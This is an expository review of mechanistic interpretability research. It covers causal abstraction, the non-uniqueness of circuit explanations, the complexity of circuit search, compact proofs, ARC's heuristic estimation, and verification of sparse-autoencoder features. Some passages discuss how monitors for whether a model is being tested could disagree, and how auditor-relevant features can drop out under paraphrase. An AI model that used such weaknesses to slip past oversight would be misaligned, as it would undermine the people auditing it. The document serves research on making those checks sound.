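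The second set used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A text that introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. The largest model began to learn this task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began. The algorithm could also be matched to the two smallest models, which never learned the task, though less accurately after training than before.

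These maps also worked on new sentences, so they had not just memorised their training examples. But IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on sentences with names that had not occurred in training.

### What could justify a restriction

Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction can still be useful, but that it needs an assumption about how networks encode information. Geiger, Harding and Icard include such an assumption in their definition, under which a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. If that class contains only rotations, the theorem no longer applies. Researchers still need a reason for their choice of class, because otherwise they are deciding in advance what they can find.

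One possible reason to prefer linear maps is that later layers can read a direction directly, whereas a ten-layer map may compute things that the network never does. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default, but networks can use other encodings. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and marking its position by the length of the vector. They knew of no such encoding of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the studies they survey assumed linear maps.

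Even linear maps leave a lot of freedom. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space means choosing k(d − k) numbers. The GPT-2 study of addition used 256 of 768 dimensions, which gives 131,072 adjustable numbers for a task with only 1,000 possible inputs. Sutter and colleagues also found linear maps whose IIA was higher than the model's own accuracy at the task, so the maps probably supplied part of the answer.

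A better justification comes from the explanation's purpose. If it is meant to predict what the network does in new cases, its map must work on inputs unlike those used to find it, whether or not the map is linear. The nonlinear maps failed this test in the experiment with unseen names. However, the result depends on how different the new inputs are, and a map could also fail because it was fitted on too few names to learn an encoding that really exists.

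Another check is to test the maps on a model with random weights. The eight-layer map scored about equally well before and after the model was trained, so its score does not measure what the model learned. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as evidence for linear encodings but say they cannot formalise the intuition. A few years earlier, researchers who used probes faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They proposed several remedies, including control tasks and description length, but did not settle on one.

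A perfect score is not always desirable, either. Suppose a network treats one particular pair of different objects as if they were the same. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, while the same algorithm without the exception scores slightly lower. But only the algorithm without the exception lets a researcher say that the network made a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that on many philosophical accounts, a state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it. Researchers who want to talk about representations may therefore have to prefer a slightly less accurate explanation, and they again need a reason for choosing it.

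### Every explanation of a very small network

Even with sensible limits on the map, a network may have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. Méloux and colleagues ask whether the accepted tests of interpretability similarly narrow the possible explanations to one.

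Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in both of the directions that researchers use. They first started from the network, deleting every possible set of parts and keeping the 85 circuits that still gave the right answers. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND, that fits its activations. Each circuit had an average of 536 complete labellings that fit, for a total of 45,543. In the other direction, they started from two algorithms for computing XOR and looked for ways to place each one onto groups of neurons with an IIA of 1. Both algorithms had such placements, 159 in total.

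When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

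These totals exaggerate the disagreement, because many of the labellings are nearly the same. In one circuit that the study lists in full, an early neuron represents P, "the inputs are not both 1", and another represents Q, "neither input is 1". One labelling of a later neuron is "P or Q", and another is "P". P is true whenever Q is, so the two labels agree on every input. An experimenter could still separate them by combining the first neuron's activation from a run on (1, 1), where P is false, with the second neuron's from a run on (0, 0), where Q is true, a combination the network never produces by itself. The test that the labellings passed includes no interventions, and the study's IIA swaps one variable at a time, so neither can distinguish the two labels.

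Joint swaps would probably eliminate many of the labellings, but they would not obviously reduce the 85 circuits to one, since each circuit computes XOR without the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also give a causal reason for what it leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest candidate would be enough, because two completely different explanations may differ in size by a single neuron.

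A language model is very different from a network with six hidden neurons, and fewer alternative explanations may fit it because it has to perform many tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

### Comparing networks without explaining them

Researchers may be able to tell whether two networks have the same explanation even if they cannot single out the explanation of either one. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a test for this that does not require writing down either interpretation. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

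Nobody can list every such network, so the test uses a sample. It takes two models and produces a variant of each by altering components that are not part of the circuit for the task. Such changes should leave the interpretation intact. The test then compares the models' activations, counting two models as similar if a linear transformation turns the activations of one into those of the other. If the interpretations are the same, a model should resemble its own variant more closely than it resembles the other model only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each side, and s counts how often the model's own variant is closer:

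$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

The score is 1 if the comparisons come out evenly and 0 if a model's own variant always wins.

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once, four by sorting the list and two by looking for duplicates. They then turned each program into 100 different transformers. Congruity was high between transformers built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs, so the score also reflects whether different programs use a similar approach.

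They then used the task of predicting who receives an object, as in the example with Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had traced this behaviour by hand and found one circuit in two GPT-2 models and a different one across the Pythia models. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models. If such results hold up, a researcher could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and apply the explanation to the one with 2.8 billion.

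A third experiment compared how GPT-2 identifies parts of speech with how it predicts the next token. The score was 0.48 for tokens in general and higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar.

The test only partly avoids the problem of uniqueness, because someone must already know which components lie outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that many circuits can pass for the right one. Its measure of similarity is also linear, so it needs the same justification as a linear map. The formula can also give a perfect score to two models that are easy to tell apart. If one model's own variant always wins and the other's always loses, s/n is 1. The test is good at ruling out a shared interpretation between models that behave alike, which no comparison of their outputs could do.

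### An order for the evidence

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* addresses the same difficulty by proposing rules for research instead of a new measure. It argues that researchers too readily use one kind of evidence to support claims that need another kind. It reports no new experiments and draws many of its lessons from neuroscience, where scientists made similar mistakes earlier.

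It proposes five principles and warns that the results of applying any of them depend on how one measures. Researchers should treat the unit of explanation, such as the neuron or the circuit, as a hypothesis to test against other units. They should separate information present in the network from information the network uses. They should distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does, and then work out how the components depend on one another. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across training runs and models, and reconsider the choice of unit if something else is more stable.

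The distinction between mattering and having a particular role is the least familiar of these. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts the bird's singing at once, but the singing recovers after the region is permanently destroyed. The region affects singing, but the first experiment alone would have exaggerated its role, because sudden silence also disturbs the regions that receive its signals. Ablating an attention head can also mislead, since later components may partly compensate. The paper recommends stating which operation a component performs and predicting what should change after an intervention, where, and by how much. The table of partial sums gives such predictions, and only one row fits "this location holds a + b", while every row except the first fits "this location matters".

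A study of mice shows how combining interventions can reveal organisation. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in both halves of its brain predicts what it will do. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each half can therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on a single half could have established. The XOR labels also require a combined intervention, because only a joint swap separates them.

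These principles would have prevented some of the field's errors, such as treating a successful probe as proof that the network uses the information the probe detects. But they do not guarantee a unique explanation, and they include no rule for when to stop. A researcher who follows all of them may still have two explanations that no experiment has yet distinguished. Another experiment is then needed, and the principles do not specify which one to run.

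### Whether several explanations do any harm

On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues discuss sympathetically, having more than one explanation is not a problem, because explanations are tools and several tools may do the same job. A dispute about DAS shows the appeal of this view. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activity along learned directions can change a model's output by activating a normally dormant pathway, in which case the explanation misdescribes how the model usually works. Defenders of DAS replied, among other things, that researchers can still use the directions to predict and control the model. Both sides could be right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

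In physics, two different explanations can both be correct. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but predict the same result for every possible experiment, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. A physicist can also normally translate one into the other. Few rival explanations of a network have been shown to agree this closely.

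How much the differences between explanations matter depends on where the explanations agree. If they agree on all inputs and under all interventions, choosing between them is a matter of taste. If they agree on all inputs but not under interventions, like the two labels in the XOR network, the difference matters to someone who wants to edit the network but not to someone who only uses it. Language models are usually a worse case, because researchers can check agreement only on the texts they have tried. Suppose two sets of directions both seem to hold the variable "this conversation is a test", with perfect IIA on every text tried so far. Monitors built on them could still give opposite readings for a new conversation, and at most one of them would be correct. Researchers want an explanation, rather than more tests of behaviour, mainly to predict such cases. Barez and colleagues still list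 the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem.

A narrower version of the pragmatic view is therefore right. If every explanation that passes the tests makes the same prediction about a new case, a researcher can rely on that prediction as far as the tests are reliable, without knowing which explanation is true. If the explanations disagree, checking that case is a useful experiment. Both uses require a list of the rival explanations, and so far researchers have produced complete lists only for networks with a handful of neurons.

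## The cost of finding explanations and the guarantees they give

Listing the rival explanations of a larger network would require searching a very large number of candidates. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so even if circuits contain only attention heads, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible circuits.

A search can be easy even when there are many candidates. Forty numbers can be arranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ orders, but a computer can sort them with fewer than 200 comparisons because each comparison rules out many orders at once. How much computation it takes to find a circuit depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

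### Which circuits researchers can find quickly

Much is known about how hard it is to compute explanations of MLPs. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) treat every neuron as a unit and any subset of neurons as a possible circuit. They call a circuit sufficient if it still gives the network's output when all the other neurons are deleted. A local query requires this only for given inputs, while a global query requires it for every possible input.

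| What the researcher wants | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit below a chosen size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons that transfers another run's output when patched | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
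| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be indispensable to it | Fast | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Fast | Open |

"Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the network. A computer can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The global search for a sufficient circuit is probably harder still, because even checking a candidate would mean confirming that it matches the network on every possible combination of inputs, and 100 binary inputs have about 10³⁰ combinations. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

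Finding a small sufficient circuit remains hard in general, even when the network is shallow. Allowing some extra neurons does not remove the difficulty, because no fast method can guarantee a circuit that exceeds the smallest one by at most a fixed number of neurons.

The circuit with one indispensable neuron, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal, is much easier to find. Suppose a researcher lists the neurons in any order and deletes them from the front. The output is right before any deletions and, in the usual case, wrong after all of them, so some deletion in between must turn a right output into a wrong one. The researcher can find such a deletion by deleting the first half of the list, checking the output, and then repeatedly halving the stretch that contains a change. This takes at most 16 runs for the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small. The neurons that remained just before that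 deletion form a sufficient circuit, and the deleted neuron is indispensable to it. But the circuit may also contain thousands of neurons that it does not need.

Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular search methods find circuits of this kind. A 2023 method by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time, as long as the behaviour barely changes. It keeps two components that cancel each other out, even though removing both would change nothing. The resulting circuit may therefore be sufficient but not minimal, and it can vary with the order in which the method tries the components.

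Some useful checks are feasible because they involve few components. To check whether an output persists whichever members of a group of 20 neurons or attention heads are removed, a researcher has to test about a million combinations. This would reveal two heads that can each substitute for the other, if both are in the group.

### What worst-case hardness rules out

Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to turn every case of a known hard problem into a case of the new one. For circuit finding, they construct networks that encode cases of the known problem. Gradient descent may never produce such networks, so the proofs do not show that circuits in trained networks are hard to find.

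Satisfiability illustrates the difference. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use software to solve industrial cases with huge numbers of variables. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate the NP-complete circuit queries into satisfiability and use the same software. They are less hopeful that trained networks have a structure that makes the general queries easy, and cite the mixed results of existing search methods. Those results are weak evidence, though, because a poor method can also fail on an easy problem.

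The proofs rule out a fast method that finds the smallest sufficient circuit in every MLP, unless the widely held belief about NP is wrong. A fast method for trained networks must therefore either find a weaker kind of circuit or use some property that trained networks have and arbitrary networks lack. A mathematical framework with a definite starting point would have to identify that property.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it shortens

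Once researchers have an explanation, they can ask what it allows them to prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this into a score. Their proofs consist of a calculation C on a model's weights and a mathematical argument that, for every model M of the chosen type,

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy}(M)$$

Running the calculation on a particular model then gives a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The number of operations in C measures the length of the proof, and the ratio of the guaranteed accuracy to the true one measures its tightness. Researchers can always prove that accuracy is at least zero without looking at the model, or find the exact accuracy by running the model on every input, which takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should let them prove a bound close to the exact accuracy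 with much less computation.

The team trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one attention head, a 32-dimensional residual stream and no MLP. Elhage and colleagues' path expansion divides such a model into a QK table, an OV table and a direct path. In all 151 models, the head attends more to larger numbers, and increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The head then copies what it attends to.

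The four positions allow 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, different inputs. To check fewer of them, Gross and colleagues used the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, suppose the model answers 40 on every sequence that ends in 30 and contains only 40, 30 and 12, and on every sequence that ends in 30 and contains only 40, 30 and 7. Roughly speaking, it must then also answer 40 on the sequence 12, 40, 7, 30. The proof therefore only has to cover sequences with at most three different numbers.

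Even shorter proofs treat the three paths separately and replace large tables with simpler approximations. The guarantees below are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| At most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Paths treated separately | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| QK table and direct path also simplified | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
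| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% | 2¹³ |

The unexplained dimensions are the numbers that someone who accepts the explanation would still have to look up to describe the model fully. Without any explanation, there are 2³⁰ of them, 64 logits for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The proof based on three different numbers needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses less than five percentage points. The last proof guarantees only about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million.

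This score is more demanding than most tests of explanations because a plausible explanation gets no credit unless it shortens a proof. A proof must also allow for the worst values the unexplained parts could take, which ordinary ablation and patching do not. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose QK table was closer to the simplified version. The score therefore reflects something about the explanation as well as the skill of the person writing the proof.

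However, the method needs an exact statement of what the model should do. "Output the largest number" is such a statement, but nobody has an equally exact definition of a good answer to a medical question. The team also found its explanation with the usual methods, and the proofs gave it no fundamentally new insight into the models.

### How small errors spoil the guarantee

The QK table in these models is very nearly a single pattern, in which attention grows with the size of the number. The strength of this pattern, measured by the table's largest singular value, is about 7,800, while the next singular value is about 13. Ignoring everything but the main pattern therefore causes little error, but this is difficult to prove without much computation.

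The table is the product of four smaller matrices, each of which also has a small remainder that the explanation does not cover. A short proof has to limit the combined effect of these remainders without multiplying the matrices out. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) show how quickly such limits loosen. The largest difference within a row of the leftover table is about 1.8 when calculated exactly. A method that saves computation by multiplying out only some of the matrices gives a limit of about 5.7, and one that works through them one at a time gives about 97.

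Simple arithmetic suggests why this gets worse in larger models. Each entry in the product of two matrices of width d is a sum of d terms. If the terms are equally large and their signs are random, the sum is typically about √d times the size of one term. In the worst case, all the signs agree and the sum is d times as large as one term. The worst case is then larger than the typical case by a factor of

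$$\frac{d}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt d$$

for every multiplication. Three multiplications in a row give a factor of about 180 at width 32 and about 21,000 at width 768. A network with many layers has far more than three. The true error can remain small throughout, but a proof that knows nothing about the signs cannot use this. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why random errors fail to add up.

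The remainder may also contain structure that the researchers have missed. A reader of the team's companion post, *Compact proofs of model performance via mechanistic interpretability*, proposed replacing the supposed noise with real random noise. The team answered that the limit for its model was about four standard deviations worse than for random noise. In very preliminary tests on modular addition, randomising the remainder damaged performance about as steeply as the proofs suggested. The researchers concluded that it may be fairly rare for an explanation to leave a remainder that is truly noise but cannot be proved harmless. If so, better explanations could improve the guarantees more than better proof techniques.

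### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, wants to relax the standard of proof instead. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC describes its aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations rather than ones in ordinary language.

The approach goes back to *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu published in 2022. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Xu, describes its subject as the problem of formalising heuristic mathematical reasoning. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming its parts are unrelated, then correct the estimate when they learn of a connection. The estimate is not certain, but it does not have to allow for the remaining errors combining in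 the worst possible way.

Suppose that one neuron is active when a + b is positive and another when a + c is positive. The inputs a, b and c are independent, and each comes from the same bell curve centred on zero. Each neuron is active half the time, so a first estimate of how often both are active is

$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$$

We can correct the estimate by noting that both neurons take a as an input. Both are active exactly when a is larger than both −b and −c. Since a, −b and −c all follow the same bell curve, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the corrected estimate is ⅓. This happens to be the exact answer here. In a large network, further connections would lead to further corrections.

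Such reasoning is most valuable for rare events. *Competing with sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center in 2025, gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it would take about 10¹⁸ random trials, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

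ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it uses the word for estimates derived from a network's structure without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs only 0 or 1, and a hundred random inputs all give 1. Someone relying on samples would conclude that the average output is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would include those hundred outputs, but the expected output for all other inputs would stay the same until there was a structural reason to change it.

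### The conjecture that structure has an explanation

This programme rests on what Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls the no-coincidence principle, the general belief that if a network behaves in a way that is extremely unlikely according to a simple heuristic estimate, there must be a structural reason. One of the post's comparisons is with a random-looking circuit of reversible logic gates that turns out to return every input unchanged. With three bits, a random rearrangement of the eight possible inputs would do this only once in 40,320 cases, so one would look for a reason in how the gates are arranged.

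ARC's matching sampling principle is a more precise version. Random sampling has a known accuracy for a given amount of computation. The principle holds that, with the right explanation π, a mechanistic method G can do at least as well in about the same time:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

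Here M_θ is a network with parameters θ, and ε sets the permitted error. The right-hand side is the average error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The explanation cannot be much longer than the parameters. The network's input has two parts, c and x, because an explanation of a single average could simply contain the answer, but an explanation of limited length cannot as easily contain the answers for every possible c.

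The summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. The definition would be unusual because ARC expects many explanations to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so an algorithm would read them instead. ARC has therefore dropped the requirement that an explanation be short and readable, so its approach could succeed even if human-readable descriptions turn out to be impossible.

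The general belief is hard to refute, because a researcher who finds no reason for a coincidence may not have looked in the right place. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has little evidence from structured networks. *A Mike's-Eye View*, a post by an ARC researcher, acknowledges that the group does not fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type and that continued failure on simple examples would be a huge red flag.

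Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does on each input. If someone scrambled a network's parameters this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to record structure as training creates it. According to a variant of the matching sampling principle, finding the explanation should then take at most about as long as training. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the whole programme an ambitious bet.

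### Beating random samples on random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made the most progress on problems that have no trained structure to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that compete with sampling on several kinds of random mathematical problem, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas. In May 2026, ARC published theorems and experiments on neural networks, but only on MLPs with random weights.

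In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of one particular network over normally distributed inputs. They keep a summary of how the activations in each layer are distributed and calculate how the next layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network.

The summary consists of cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones measure how the activations vary together. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. A weight matrix transforms the cumulants by an exact rule. At each nonlinearity, Wu and colleagues expand the function into a series of polynomials and keep only as many terms as they need. With cumulants up to order K in a network of width n,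 the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{n^K}$$

The errors therefore matter less in wider networks, the opposite of what happens in worst-case proofs. The improvement comes from treating the weights as random, since random weights rarely line up in the most harmful way. The team proved that its best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to n when the number of layers is fixed, the nonlinearities are polynomial and the error limits are strict enough.

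In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants of order 4. The comparison counts arithmetic operations. The current software spends most of its running time on a small share of those operations, so the advantage in running time is still smaller.

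The results on rare events are closer to what ARC needs. The team estimated how often an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero when the probability is below one in 5,695. The new method still had a relative error below 30 per cent at probabilities a hundred times smaller.

None of this yet applies to a trained language model. Training gives the weights a structure that the method does not account for, and real text does not follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but leave this to future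 work.

### Testing features on paraphrases

For ordinary language models, the available guarantees concern a second network that researchers interpret in place of the original. This second network can be a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input through a few active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026), Ladner and Althoff call both interpretable replacement networks and ask whether their features persist when the input is reworded.

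They measured the overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after changing the sentence by dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in either. Two lists that share 15 features score 15/25, or 0.6, and two that share 10 score 10/30, or 0.33. A minor change replaces one word with a dictionary synonym, a medium change replaces all the content words before the word under study, and in a major change a language model rewrites the sentence. The table gives averages over all layers.

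| Model | Replacement network | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | SAE | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
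| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These scores come from deliberate attempts to disturb the features, so a better attack could lower them further. But some of the changes in the features may be appropriate. A dictionary lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so replacing a word with a synonym can alter the meaning, and a good list of features should then change too.

The study's most striking example is a request to "culture a sample", where features about biology would alert a safety auditor. Ladner and Althoff searched the space between the activations that different wordings produce and found a point where all four biological features dropped out of the eight strongest. That point need not correspond to any sentence, so the example shows that the features are fragile in that region, but not that a user could hide the request by writing "somebody" instead of "someone".

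### What a verifier can certify

Attacks reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Ladner and Althoff therefore used a verifier, a program that calculates with whole regions of activations at once. Suppose a neuron's input z lies somewhere between −1 and 3. Its ReLU output then always satisfies

$$0.75\,z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.75\,z + 0.75$$

The verifier replaces the nonlinear function with this band, which is easier to use in later calculations. The band also includes outputs that the neuron never produces, so the final limits, though always valid, may be loose. Exact verification is NP-hard, and giving up exactness makes the calculation feasible. Checking one sentence in one block took a median of about 1.4 minutes on a laptop.

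The verifier looks for a bound δ on how far any coordinate of the replacement network's output can differ from the original's anywhere in the region. In layer 1 of GPT-2, it certified a typical δ below 1 for the SAE, which is comparable to how much the model's own activations change between wordings. Certified errors were larger in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds alone do not explain the increase.

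Ladner and Althoff then retrained OpenAI's SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the errors that the verifier allows. The certified error fell by about 90 per cent, and the average number of active features fell by 81 per cent, to 13.9.

Even after retraining, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to the instability of GPT-2, which changed its prediction of the next token for 21 per cent of the minor paraphrases. A faithful account of the model has to change when the model's behaviour does, but the prediction stayed the same for the other 79 per cent. Loose limits could also account for part of the low count. The choice of 20 is a further problem, because an SAE with about 14 active features often has to fill the list with inactive ones.

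A certificate of stable features is useful only alongside a small certified error. An SAE that always activated the same 20 features would pass the stability test but reveal nothing about the model.

The guarantees so far cover one layer at a time. Earlier in 2026, Hadad, Katz and Bassan, in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed circuit discovery with provable guarantees, which Ladner and Althoff cite as work on vision models. To cover a whole language model, Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately, then showing that every activation leaving one block falls inside the region verified for the next. The regions verified so far are still too small for this, by a factor of about five in layer 6 of GPT-2. Even a proof covering the whole model would not show that the replacement network has a feature for every property an auditor is looking for.

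## Theories that predict internal structure before anyone looks

An auditor could check whether a list of features is complete if a theory specified in advance what the network has to represent. Researchers have such a theory for artificial data. Before they train a network, they can work out what information about the data's source a perfect predictor needs.

### Beliefs about hidden states

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B, and produces a string of 0s and 1s. It emits a 0 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.2 in state B. An observer who starts with even odds and sees a 0 should now give state A the probability

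$$\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9 + 0.5\times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

If the source can switch states after each token, the observer also has to allow for a switch. The table gives the probability that the source is in state A when it produces the next token.

| Tokens so far | Source never switches | Source switches one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 0, then 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
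| 1, then 0 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Without switching, the observer only has to count the 0s and 1s. With switching, the order matters too, because recent tokens are better evidence about the present state. If η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, the general rule for updating it on a token x is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\,\mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another, and the division makes the new probabilities sum to one. Statisticians call such a source a hidden Markov model and the observer's probabilities a belief state.

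Two histories that lead to the same belief state give the same predictions about the entire future, so a perfect predictor doesn't need to retain which one occurred. But it must distinguish belief states that imply different probabilities for later tokens, even when they imply the same probabilities for the next one.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token maps the triangle onto a smaller region inside it, and the next token does the same to that region. After many tokens, the possible beliefs often form a fractal. Anyone who knows the matrices can plot this shape without a network.

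### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for the shape in a trained model. They trained a small transformer to predict the output of Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three tokens. They recorded the 64 numbers in the final residual stream for every possible input, then used linear regression to find the flat projection that best matched the calculated beliefs. The projection closely resembled the predicted fractal.

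A regression on 64 numbers can produce a desired picture by chance, so the team ran several controls. When they fitted the projection on 20 per cent of the inputs, it still placed the other 80 per cent correctly. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which keeps the fractal but breaks its link to the text, the projected points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The shape also emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the model's loss fell.

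Mess3's belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that represented only the probabilities would show the same fractal. To separate the two, the team used a second source, which emits two random bits and then a 1 if exactly one of them was 1. This source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched distances between next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31).

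In this second network, however, no single layer contained the geometry, and the researchers found it only after joining the activations of all layers. The theory predicted what information the network would hold but not where, and it does not guarantee a linear encoding. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer built by hand to solve the same task, in which the beliefs are not linearly readable. They made no interventions, so the 2024 experiments showed that the state can be read from the network but not that the network uses it.

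### Predicting the attention pattern

Exact updating works through a text token by token, while an attention layer reads all earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a one-layer transformer should do under this restriction. It can start from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and add a separate correction for each token:

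$$\bar r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\left(\pi\, T^{|z_s}\, T^{\,d-s} - \pi\right)$$

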